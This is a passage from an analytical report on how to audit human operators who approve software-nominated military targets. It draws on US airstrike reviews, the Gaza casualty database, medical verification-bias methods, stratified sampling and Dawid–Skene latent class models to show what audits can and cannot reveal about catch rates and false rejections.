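| Invalid target | A family dies in a car mistaken for a bomb | A civilian dies alone and the record calls him a fighter |

In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. Those deaths don't show whether the operator should have approved the target. Targeting the lone civilian in the last cell is the kind of error that an operator should catch, but no review includes him.

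In May 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general completed a classified evaluation of the policies for ensuring that "only valid military targets are struck" and, according to the redacted version, found the process sound. But an invalid target can still pass through a sound process if the intelligence is wrong. Captain Bill Urban, a US Central Command spokesman, told the Times that an honest mistake made with the best available information is not in itself a cause for disciplinary action. That may be a fair rule for discipline, but such a mistake still counts as a miss when measuring how often operators catch invalid targets.

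### What reporters found on the ground

The Times also visited the sites of 60 incidents in Iraq and Syria that the military had called credible, and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of those 60 sites, reporters found the exact point of impact as well as survivors and witnesses. They examined wreckage and checked deaths against death certificates, identity documents and hospital records. This evidence is much closer to ground truth than aerial video because it doesn't rely on the intelligence behind the strike.

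The Pentagon's records list mistaking civilians for fighters as a factor in only 4% of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, former Pentagon and State Department adviser Lawrence Lewis and a colleague had warned of "systematic undercounting of misidentifications" when few troops were on the ground to check.

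The largest disagreement concerned Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016 US forces bombed what they took to be three ISIS staging areas there and reported killing 85 fighters. After reports of a massacre, a military investigation concluded that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. The Times documented the victims by name, house by house, and found that more than 120 villagers had died while sheltering in four homes. Residents said there was no evidence that ISIS had been near any of the homes. The military had revised its estimate of civilian deaths but kept its assumption that the target was a gathering of fighters.

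The 17% figure is fairly uncertain. If it refers to the 35 sites with the best evidence, it amounts to six incidents, and sampling error alone leaves a range of about 8% to 33% for the true figure. The reporters did not visit a random sample of strike sites, and residents may not know of a neighbour's ties to ISIS or may prefer not to mention them. These problems make the size of the gap doubtful, but sampling error does not easily explain a case like Tokhar.

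Both percentages describe strikes that had already attracted attention because civilians may have died, and they leave out nominations that never led to a strike, so neither is the invalid share, π. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strikes have confirmed civilian deaths, and investigators find a misidentified target in 17 of the 100. Then at least 1.7% of the 1,000 strikes hit an invalid target. The other 900 might all have hit valid targets, or many might have hit civilians whom the records call fighters.

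A minimum like this can still say something about the operators. Suppose that operators approve 9,900 of 10,000 nominations, that forces strike all 9,900, and that at least 1.7% of the struck targets, or about 168, were invalid. The operators rejected only 100 nominations. Even if all 100 rejections were right, the operators caught at most 100 of 268 invalid nominations, so h can't exceed 37%. In general, if q is the invalid share among approved targets:

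h ≤ R/(R + Aq)

This ceiling on the catch rate is tighter than the earlier one, and it uses evidence from strikes instead of a guess about π. It holds only if q and the approval rate come from the same operation. The figures from Iraq and Syria can't be applied directly to Lavender or Maven, because people chose most of the targets in those two countries from video and intelligence reports, under different rules.

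### US reviews since 2025

The US military tried to improve its reviews after these findings, then cut most of the staff responsible. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) made a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm standing policy. According to NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties*, the instruction required prompt and thorough assessments of whether an operation had probably caused civilian casualties or damaged civilian objects. Even these improved reviews assessed harm rather than whether the target's nomination was valid.

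The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, founded in 2023 to support this work, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents, including the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, said the Pentagon had kept a "thread of the program" mostly so it could claim to be following the law.

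Criticism might lead to a partial reversal of the cuts, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a group on civilian protection that it had co-founded, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

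The Pentagon still publishes some figures, but its count for 2025 excluded all deaths from airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Counts from before and after the cuts are hard to compare, because a fall in confirmed cases could mean that forces made fewer mistakes or that fewer people were looking for them. An AI assistant could help a small staff review more allegations, but if it searches only the military's own records, it will miss anything they leave out.

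### Circular verification

A check can't reveal an error in the evidence behind a strike if it relies on that same evidence. Suppose an intelligence file wrongly links a man to an armed group, an operator approves him as a target, and a strike kills him. If assessors then use the same file to establish who he was, they will wrongly conclude that he was a militant.

In the earlier decision table, the operator approved 951 nominations, of which 60 were invalid. If forces struck all 951 and assessors relied on the original files, they would report no invalid targets. If new evidence revealed that six of the 60 were invalid, they would report that 0.6% of the approved targets were invalid, when the true figure was 6.3%. The reported figure depends mainly on how often new evidence turns up, and hardly at all on how well the operator judged the files.

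Classing the dead as combatants by default has a similar effect and requires no file. The best-known example is Operation Haymaker, a US special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan described in leaked documents that The Intercept published in 2015 as part of *The Drone Papers*. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The military generally recorded the others as enemies killed in action. The person who leaked the documents said the military used this label unless later evidence showed that the dead were not combatants.

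The documents don't show that everyone but the 35 was a civilian, though critics often cite these figures as if they did. Some of the others may have been fighters travelling with the target. The label "enemy" can't settle the question, because the documents show that the military could apply it without knowing who the person was. They also don't establish that the 35 were valid targets, since a strike can kill the intended person even if he was wrongly put on the list.

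In Gaza, the Israeli army at first counted dead militants largely from commanders' reports. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, describes a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. An earlier Haaretz investigation found that only 10 of the 200 "terrorists" the army said one division had killed could be verified as Hamas operatives.

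Neither case proves that the rest were civilians, since members of armed groups can be unarmed and unidentified. But an intelligence source who accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death", and that the brigade's reports would have implied killing 200% of the Hamas operatives in the area. Unless the army had badly underestimated how many operatives were there, at least half of the people reported killed were not Hamas operatives.

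The opposite shortcut is to count only women and children as civilians. Airwars objects that this implicitly treats every adult man as a militant. This count would also miss any invalid target who was a man, and when software nominates suspected fighters, most invalid targets are probably men.

### What the 83% figure means

The Israeli army later replaced commanders' estimates with a database of names, which its intelligence directorate manages. As +972 Magazine describes it, the database listed 47,653 Palestinians whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The list reportedly came from the groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify. In May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in total. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths:

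(53,000 − 8,900)/53,000 = 83%

The figure rises to 86% if only certain deaths are counted. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks deaths in wars worldwide, called such a proportion unusually high, especially over such a long period.

It is tempting to conclude that 83% of the targets were invalid, but the figure counts everyone who died, not just the people whom the army meant to kill. Suppose that every strike kills its target and, on average, b civilian bystanders. If q is again the invalid share among the targets, the civilian share of deaths is:

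(q + b)/(1 + b)

Very different combinations of q and b give the same result:

| Bystanders killed per target | Invalid share among targets | Civilian share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 83% |
| 3.5 | 25% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 0 | 83% | 83% |

If every target was valid, as in the first row, about five bystanders would have died for each of the 8,900 operatives. +972 and Local Call had earlier reported that the army authorised far more than that, up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative and more than 100 for a senior commander. Airwars found that, when civilians died alongside relatives in October 2023, an average of at least 15 family members died together. The 83% figure therefore doesn't show whether the targets were valid, and an army could kill civilians on a vast scale even if its operators never approved an invalid target.

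The formula simplifies the real situation. Many people in Gaza died in ground fighting, in strikes on buildings or while seeking aid, where no operator had nominated or approved a person as the target. Some strikes hit homes after the target had left and killed only bystanders. An operative in the database may also have died as a bystander in a strike on someone else. The reported figures don't link any death to a nomination.

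### Objections to the figure

The army's first statement on the investigation did not dispute the numbers. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army called the figures incorrect and said that they "do not reflect the data available in the IDF's systems", but it did not specify which were wrong or give others. It also said that its own assessments of dead militants relied partly on bomb damage assessment. That method can help to show that a building collapsed on someone, but identifying that person as a militant requires other evidence.

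A more substantial objection is that the database leaves out some fighters. The journalists' own sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database omits operatives the army couldn't identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. It also omits Hamas political figures, such as mayors, whom Israel considers legitimate targets. The journalists reply that counting mayors as targets violates international law, and that the health ministry's total is probably also too low, possibly by tens of thousands.

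Middle East Eye's *Israeli military's own data suggests 83 percent of Gaza killings* (2025) raises the opposite doubt, that the army may have counted police officers, administrators and people with no link to either group as fighters. But the journalists' sources said that a specific piece of intelligence supported each death recorded as certain. That makes the database better than a commander's estimate, but the intelligence might be wrong, or might be the same intelligence that led to the strike.

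These disagreements matter a great deal for the number of civilian deaths. They matter much less for what the number can reveal about targeting:

| Fighters killed | Total deaths | Civilian share | Bystanders per target if every target was valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (certain deaths in the database) | 53,000 | 86% | 6.2 |
| 8,900 (certain and probable deaths) | 53,000 | 83% | 5.0 |
| 17,000 (earlier army estimate without names) | 53,000 | 68% | 2.1 |
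| 20,000 (army chief's claim, January 2025) | 53,000 | 62% | 1.7 |
| 8,900 | 80,000 (invented, to allow for uncounted deaths) | 89% | 8.0 |

Every row is compatible with operators who approved only valid targets, and with operators who approved many invalid ones but whose strikes killed fewer bystanders. A better death count could change which row applies, but we still couldn't tell which of those two possibilities was true.

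The army could learn more by checking the names of people it struck as targets against membership documents that it had not used to nominate them. This check would cover only the people operators had approved as targets, rather than everyone who died. A missing name would not prove that someone was a civilian, because membership lists can be incomplete or out of date.

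## What must an audit sample to measure discrimination?

Even if that check perfectly revealed the true status of everyone the army struck, the army couldn't tell how well its operators separate valid targets from invalid ones, because nobody would have checked the people the operators rejected.

Take 1,000 nominations, with membership of the armed group as the standard. The operator approves 950 and rejects 50. The army strikes all 950, and a perfect check finds that 57 of them, or 6%, were not members. The results so far fit any number of invalid nominations among the 50 rejections:

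| Invalid nominations among the 50 rejected | h | f | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.3% | No finite value |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 40 | 41% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 47% | 0% | No finite value |

The operator in the second row is rubber-stamping, since 6% of both the rejected and the approved nominations are invalid. The operator in the third row is fairly good. In both cases the army has perfect knowledge of its strikes, but the most it can prove is the 47% ceiling in the last row.

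### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long had the same problem. A biopsy is often the most reliable check for cancer, and doctors mostly recommend one to patients whose scans look abnormal. Estimates of a scan's accuracy based only on biopsied patients are therefore distorted by verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. It looks normal in the other 400, of whom only 40 have a biopsy and five are found to have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If these patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer. The scan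 would then detect 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983.

In targeting, by contrast, the missing checks are on rejections, which correspond to abnormal scans. Armed forces check approvals if they check anything. The correction needs at least a few verified cases among both approvals and rejections, so it can't help an army that has never investigated a rejection.

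Checks on struck targets give a good estimate of the share of approved targets that are invalid, which is 6% in the example. This share is equivalent to a diagnostic test's predictive value. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result. People living under the strikes may care about this share most, but it depends on the quality of both the software and the review.

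### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court sees how defendants behave on release only if it releases them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, 2026) warn that accuracy figures based on the observed outcomes may misrepresent performance. Assuming that outcomes are missing at random removes the ambiguity. Under this assumption, cases with and without a known outcome don't differ if their recorded characteristics are the same.

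A targeting audit would defeat its purpose if it assumed that rejected nominations are invalid exactly as often as approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption presupposes rubber-stamping, because it means the operator added nothing to what those characteristics already showed. With no characteristics on record, it puts three invalid nominations among the 50 rejections and gives a d′ of 0.

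A weaker assumption limits how much the hidden cases can differ from the visible ones. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, sets this limit in terms of odds and derives the full range of results compatible with it. Even unlimited data from the same process would not eliminate this range. Among the approved targets in the example, the odds of being invalid are 57 to 893, or about 0.064. If the odds among the rejected targets can be at most ten times higher or lower, between 0.6% and 39% of the rejections are invalid, and h lies between about 0.5% and 25%. But if 40 of the 50 rejections are invalid, their odds are 63 times higher, so a limit of ten would exclude the truth. The choice of limit therefore caps the estimate of the operator's ability. A higher limit is less likely to exclude the truth but gives a wider range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved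 Confounding* (2022) likewise examines how bounds on an algorithm's true positive rate vary with the assumed strength of unobserved differences.

An experiment can reveal more without any such limit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody could calculate the judge's error rate with or without the algorithm, but the researchers could calculate the difference between the two. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

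An army could do the same by splitting 2,000 nominations at random, giving operators a fuller file for one half, and checking everyone it strikes:

| | Approved | Invalid among approved | Valid among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short file | 950 | 57 | 893 |
| Fuller file | 930 | 40 | 890 |

A random split puts about as many invalid nominations in each half. The fuller file therefore led operators to catch about 17 more invalid nominations and reject about three more valid ones. The army would learn that fuller files are worth having, but not whether h had risen from 5% to 33% or from 41% to 59%. The first would be true if each half contained 60 invalid nominations, and the second if each contained 97.

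A rejected nominee either belonged to the armed group or didn't, and an auditor can try to find out which. This gives targeting an advantage over bail, where nobody can ever observe what a jailed defendant would have done on release.

### Sampling approvals and rejections

An audit that measures discrimination needs a random sample of both approved and rejected targets. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit of software that searches health records for a disease. Reviewers read the chart of every patient the software flags and a random sample of the other charts, then scale up the sample results to represent all unflagged patients. In an audit of operators, rejected targets take the place of flagged patients because there are few enough to check them all.

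Suppose auditors check all 50 rejections and find that 40 were invalid. They also check a random 200 of the 950 approvals and find 12 invalid. Let C be the number of invalid nominations that the operator caught and M the number missed:

C = 50 × 40/50 = 40

M = 950 × 12/200 = 57

The other quantities follow:

π = (C + M)/1,000 = 97/1,000 = 9.7%

h = C/(C + M) = 40/97 = 41%

f = (50 − C)/(1,000 − C − M) = 10/903 = 1.1%

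d′ = z(0.412) − z(0.011) = −0.22 + 2.29 = 2.1

Skipping the scaling is a serious mistake. The operator rejected 40 of the 52 invalid nominations the auditors saw, which gives a misleading catch rate of 77%. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, analysts who skipped the scaling overestimated sensitivity, the medical equivalent of h, by an average of 13 percentage points and underestimated specificity, the equivalent of 1 − f, by an average of 38 points.

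The estimate of 41% is also less certain than it looks. A sample with 12 invalid approvals out of 200 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share between about 3.5% and 10%. The operator may therefore have missed as few as 33 invalid nominations or as many as 97:

| | Few misses | Best estimate | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid share among approvals | 3.5% | 6% | 10% |
| Missed (M) | 33 | 57 | 97 |
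| π | 7.3% | 9.7% | 13.7% |
| h | 55% | 41% | 29% |
| f | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| d′ | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The audit rules out rubber-stamping but can't show whether the operator stops more than half of the invalid nominations or fewer than a third. The value of f barely changes, because it depends mostly on the rejections, all of which the auditors have checked. If the aim is to predict the operator's future decisions, the 50 rejections are also a sample, and 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true share between about 67% and 89%.

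Narrowing the range for h to five points either way would require checking about 570 approvals, well over half of the total. A larger operation would need to check a smaller share. With ten times as many nominations and the same rates, about 1,230 checked approvals would be enough, plus the 500 rejections.

Small samples of approvals can be badly misleading. If the auditors had checked only 40, finding two invalid approvals would put h at 46%, finding one would put it at 63%, and finding none would put it at 100%. Yet finding none would still be compatible with about 80 misses overall and an h of 33%. Cronin and Vickers found this weakness in published research. A test for cervical cancer had a reported sensitivity of 100% after correction, but a single missed case would have cut that to 70%.

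An audit's estimate can depend heavily on which records happen to be sampled. Tang and colleagues tested their method on breast cancer patients at Duke University, where reviewers had read every chart, so the true detection rate was known. The software had detected 63% of the cancers that returned within three years. The researchers then pretended to have read only 125 of the unflagged charts and repeated the exercise 500 times with different random samples. The estimates were close to the true rate on average, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%.

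A random sample of all nominations, drawn before any operator sees them, would also contain both groups, but very few rejections. In a sample of 250, the operator in the example would reject about 12. A sample like this, such as the one reportedly taken before Lavender was widely used, can estimate π but not h or f unless it includes the operator's decisions.

### Using the software's score

Software that nominates people usually gives each person a score, which auditors can use to allocate their effort better. In stratified sampling, they divide the approvals into groups by score, draw a random sample from each group, and scale its results up to the size of the group. Choi and colleagues point out that the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because they are used only to sort the files. The scores help if error rates differ between the groups.

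Suppose 250 of the 950 approvals have low scores and 700 have high ones. The auditors expect more errors among the low scores, so they check 92 of those and find 15 invalid. They check 108 of the high scores and find three:

M = 250 × 15/92 + 700 × 3/108 = 41 + 19 = 60

With 40 invalid nominations among the rejections, h is 40%. Pooling the two samples would give 18 invalid approvals out of 200, which scales up to 86 misses and an incorrect h of 32%.

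The gain in precision is usually modest. In this example, the standard error of M falls from about 14 to about 12. Tang and colleagues' simulations compared plain random sampling with a method that uses a pilot sample to decide where to sample next. Even when errors were heavily concentrated among high-risk patients, that method reduced the typical error by only about 4%, and in the breast cancer data it brought no consistent improvement. A poor choice of sample sizes can increase the error by more than a good choice reduces it. When Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy from 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points if larger groups got proportionally more checks. It was 4.6 points if every group got the same number, because most of the answers were in one or two groups.

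An audit sample must include approvals with high scores as well as low ones. Errors are easiest to find among the low scores, but auditors who checked only those would miss the wrong nominations to which the software gave high scores. Operators may also be least likely to question these nominations.

### Why complaints make a poor sample

Most real investigations begin with a complaint, as the US reviews of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria did. Suppose auditors check all 50 rejections but investigate an approval only if somebody complains. They investigate 20 strikes and find that 12 of the targets were invalid. It would be wrong to conclude either that 60% of all approved targets were invalid or that the operator missed only 12 invalid targets, which would put h at 77%.

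The National Basketball Association (NBA), for example, publishes reports on refereeing in the last two minutes of close games. They list every foul that the referees called, but only the uncalled incidents that the league's reviewers consider important. The league has described these as the more obvious plays or the ones people were talking about. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, counted 591 correct calls and 170 missed fouls in 223 games. The referees therefore called at most 591 of 761 true fouls, or 78%, by the league's judgement. If the reports list only 60% of the missed fouls, the true figure is 68%, and if they list only 30%, it is 51%.

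Complaints likewise give an upper limit on h. With twelve known misses, h can't be above 40/52, or 77%. If only a fifth of the invalid approvals led to a complaint, the operator missed 60 and h is 40%. The complaints don't show what that fraction is, but it is probably low for men who lived alone, places without a phone signal and families who fear reprisals.

Guan and Zhou's analysis also bears on comparisons between groups of decisions. Such reports allow a fair comparison only if the same fraction of unrecognised invalid targets comes to light in each group. A unit that strikes a city full of journalists will look worse than one that strikes remote villages, even if their operators are equally good, because a larger share of its mistakes will be reported.

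Statistical weighting can correct for uneven checking if every case had some chance of selection and the auditors know that chance. A strike that nobody could report had no chance of selection. Even a slight link between selection and the truth makes estimates less reliable. When Tang and colleagues made the odds of being checked 1.2 times as high for patients who had the disease, estimates of sensitivity were biased downwards and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

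Complaints can't replace a random sample, but they are still worth investigating, both for the sake of the people harmed and because each one can expose a fault that the sample would miss.

### Before or after the strike

Auditors who work before the strike can watch both the people the operator approved as targets and those the operator rejected, look for new sources on both groups and apply the same standard to each. If they find that an approved target is a civilian, they must stop the attack. The audit therefore has to record the operator's original decision as well as what happened afterwards, so that the operator isn't credited with catching a mistake that the auditor caught.

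The disadvantage of auditing before a strike is delay. If fleeting targets can't wait for an audit, the results will omit these rushed decisions, which may contain the most errors. The audit also provides little evidence about whether the person will be at the stated location when the weapon arrives. For rejected nominations, presence at the time of the strike can be checked only if someone sets a hypothetical strike time and finds out where the person is then.

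After a strike, investigators may find documents, witnesses and bodies without delaying operations. But the strike also destroys evidence. It also means that struck and unstruck targets are checked against different kinds of evidence, which medical researchers call differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether evidence of a clot emerged later. If patients with positive results get a better check than those with negative ones, both sensitivity and specificity can look too high.

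Auditors might assume that an unidentified body at a strike site was a fighter, and that someone nominated as a target but rejected was a civilian if they have done nothing suspicious since. Both assumptions favour the operator. A better design would draw the samples before the strike, collect the same evidence on everyone, and use any evidence from the strike site as an additional check.

### When auditors make mistakes

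So far the auditors have always been right. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for their errors if the error rates are known. Let s be the share of invalid nominations that an auditor recognises, e the share of valid ones that the auditor wrongly calls invalid, and r the share that the auditor calls invalid. Then:

true invalid share = (r − e)/(s − e)

Suppose s is 90% and e is 2%. Among the approvals, r was 6%, so the true share is 0.04/0.88, or 4.5%, and the operator missed 43 invalid nominations instead of 57. Among the rejections, r was 80%, so the true share is 0.78/0.88, or 89%, and the operator caught 44. Together, these corrections raise h from 41% to 51% and d′ from 2.1 to 2.5.

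Most of this change comes from the 2%. When nearly all approvals are valid, even a low rate of false alarms accounts for many of the apparent misses. If e were 6%, the auditor's false alarms could explain all of them, and the formula would put h at 100%. An army that disputes an audit will probably challenge this rate, so the auditors will need good evidence on how often they wrongly call a fighter a civilian.

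The correction also increases the uncertainty. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, it multiplies the sampling variance by 1/(s − e)², which is 1.3 in this example and would be 4 if s − e were 0.5. The error rates have to come from cases settled by other means. If there are few such cases, s and e remain uncertain however many nominations the auditors check.

A worse problem arises when auditors read the same intelligence as the operator. Suppose again that 57 approvals and 40 rejections were invalid. The auditors check every file and agree with the operator about all 40 rejections, because those files would look doubtful to anyone. But 45 of the 57 invalid approvals have convincing files, perhaps because an informant lied, and the auditors recognise only the other 12. They conclude that h is 40/52, or 77%, when it is 41%.

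Knowing the auditors' average error rate doesn't help, because the correction works only if auditors are equally good at recognising invalid nominations among approvals and among rejections. Auditors who share the operator's evidence are worst at recognising the cases that the operator missed. In this example, they recognised 52 of 97 invalid nominations, so s is 54%, and e is 0. The correction divides both counts by 0.54, which leaves h at 77% and implies that about 75 of the 50 rejections were invalid. That impossible result would alert the auditors to the problem, but in less extreme cases they would get no such warning.

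*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in panels of language models. The standard method for estimating error rates without known answers fails when raters' errors are not independent, but outside evidence on the ratings' minimum accuracy still limits the range of possible true values. Suppose tests on other cases establish that the auditors recognise at least half of the invalid nominations among approvals and never call a valid one invalid. If they estimate that the operator approved 57 invalid nominations, the true number is between 57 and 114. With 40 invalid nominations among the rejections, h is between 26% and 41%.

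Auditors also have to check decisions that nobody disputes. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, compared two methods of producing 48 forecast reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The methods gave different answers on only five reports, and checking those five was enough to prove that the methods were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each method had been right on only eight. An army that audits only the nominations on which a second analyst disagrees with the operator could miss most of the errors in the same way.

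### Blinding, independence and secrecy

Auditors who know what the operator decided may be reluctant to contradict it. In the NBA's reviews, senior managers know the referee's call and the result of the game, and they mark a decision as wrong only if the video evidence is "clear and conclusive". Doubtful cases therefore count in the referee's favour. A blinded auditor would see a file without the operator's decision, the software's score or any mention of a strike. Approvals and rejections should arrive mixed together, in the same format. Blinding is practical before a strike. After one, a photograph of rubble reveals the decision, so a separate team would have to gather the evidence and edit it before the auditors see it.

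An independent auditor needs sources that the operator didn't use and a career that doesn't depend on the result. Without new sources, even an outside judge with no stake in the result will repeat the mistakes in the original file. An officer from the same unit may learn the truth by interviewing the target's neighbours but be afraid to report it.

Secrecy makes the audit harder, because an auditor without clearance to see an intercepted message can't judge whether it was misread. Outsiders also can't draw a random sample from a list they aren't allowed to see, and an army that draws its own sample could choose flattering cases. The army could instead lodge a digital fingerprint of the full list of nominations, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. An outside body would then pick random numbers, and the army would have to produce the files at those positions.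 The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the army had left nominations off the list, so somebody would have to compare the list with the software's logs.

An army could publish the numbers of approvals and rejections, the size of each sample and the number of invalid nominations found in each without naming anyone or revealing much sensitive information. Outsiders could then repeat the calculations above, but they would still have to trust the auditors' judgement of each case.

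### Cases that nobody can decide

Some nominations will defeat even good auditors. The only witness may be dead, or an intelligence agency may refuse to release its file. Suppose the audit from before had ended like this:

| | Invalid | Valid | Undecided | Total checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 12 | 168 | 20 | 200 |
| Rejections | 32 | 8 | 10 | 50 |

The result depends on what the auditors do with the 30 undecided cases:

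| Treatment of undecided cases | Missed | Caught | h | f | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was right every time (best case) | 57 | 42 | 42% | 0.9% | 2.2 |
| Leave them out | 63 | 40 | 39% | 1.1% | 2.0 |
| All were valid | 57 | 32 | 36% | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| All were invalid | 152 | 42 | 22% | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| The operator was wrong every time (worst case) | 152 | 32 | 17% | 2.2% | 1.1 |

Leaving out the undecided cases assumes that they resemble the decided ones in each group. They probably don't, since they are undecided because the evidence is thin. The auditors should publish best-case and worst-case figures alongside any single figure, and decide how to treat undecided cases before they see the results. The standard for validity may determine that treatment. If it requires positive evidence of membership before an attack, a nomination without such evidence is invalid, and the row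 in which all undecided cases were invalid applies.

These bounds leave out sampling error. With that included, h could be anywhere from about 13% to 56%. Checking more files would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the best and worst cases. That gap closes only if somebody resolves the doubtful files.

The undecided approvals matter more than the undecided rejections, because each approval in the sample represents almost five nominations and each rejection only one. If further investigation established that all 20 undecided approvals were valid, h would lie between 36% and 42%. If it instead settled all ten undecided rejections and found eight of them invalid, h could still be anywhere from 21% to 41%. Mansouri recommends first investigating the hidden cases that remove the most ambiguity for their cost. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was already known, revealing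 about 16% of the hidden outcomes in that order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%.

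## Can comparisons between reviewers replace a known answer?

An audit works only if somebody can find out which nominations were valid. When nobody can, an army could have several people review the same nominations separately and infer their error rates from how often they agree. If two of them reject the same file out of a thousand, they probably noticed the same fault, because two careless rejections would seldom fall on the same file. Statisticians have used this reasoning to assess medical tests and juries without knowing the right answers.

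### Inferring errors from agreement

The usual method is a latent class model. It assumes that every nomination belongs to one of two hidden classes, taken here to be valid and invalid, and that each reviewer has a fixed catch rate, h, and false-rejection rate, f. The analyst then finds the values of π, h and f that best fit the pattern of approvals and rejections.

Suppose three people each review the same 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are invalid by the standard of membership in the armed group. Each reviewer has an h of 0.40 and an f of 0.01, like the operator in the earlier decision table, and they make their mistakes independently. On average, the results would be:

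| Reviewers who reject | Nominations | Of these, invalid |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 6 |
| Two | 29 | 29 |
| One | 70 | 43 |
| None | 895 | 22 |

The analyst sees who rejected what, but not the last column. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the missing figures. They were interested in patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their method alternates between two calculations, which the documentation for a program by Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes as estimating the true answers from the error rates and then the error rates from the answers. For the three reviewers, it could work like this:

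1. Guess the probability that each nomination is invalid, for example by using the share of reviewers who rejected it. A nomination with one rejection starts at 33%.
2. Calculate π and each reviewer's h and f as if those guesses were right. A nomination at 33% counts as a third of an invalid nomination and two-thirds of a valid one.
3. Use the new π, h and f to recalculate the probability for each nomination.
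4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

In this example, the first round estimates π at 4.9%, h at 55% and f at 2.3%. The probability for a nomination with two rejections then rises from 67% to 93%, and for one with a single rejection it falls from 33% to 21%. Further rounds of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", gradually bring the estimates to the true values of 10%, 40% and 1%.

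A majority vote would class only 35 nominations as invalid. The model estimates 100 because single rejections are so common compared with double and triple ones, which implies that each reviewer misses many invalid nominations. It estimates that 22 of the 895 unanimously approved nominations are invalid, but it can't identify which ones.

In a sample of this size, small chance differences can change the estimates a lot. If there had been four unanimous rejections instead of six, with as many double and single rejections as before, the model's estimate of h would be about 29%. Nine unanimous rejections would raise it to about 49%. Differences this small are common, so an army would need many thousands of nominations to get a precise estimate. The reviewers could share the work. According to the guide to Stan, a program for statistical modelling, Dawid and Skene's model extends fairly easily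 to cases that not every reviewer has seen.

### Equations and unknowns

Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of approvals and rejections. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so the last follows from the other seven, and the data give seven equations. The seven unknowns are π and each reviewer's h and f. Two reviewers can produce only four patterns, which give three equations for five unknowns.

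Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to manage with two. They applied both tests to everyone in two populations in which the disease was not equally common. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three equations and only one unknown:

| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one population | 3 | 5 |
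| Two reviewers, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three reviewers, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four reviewers, one population | 15 | 9 |

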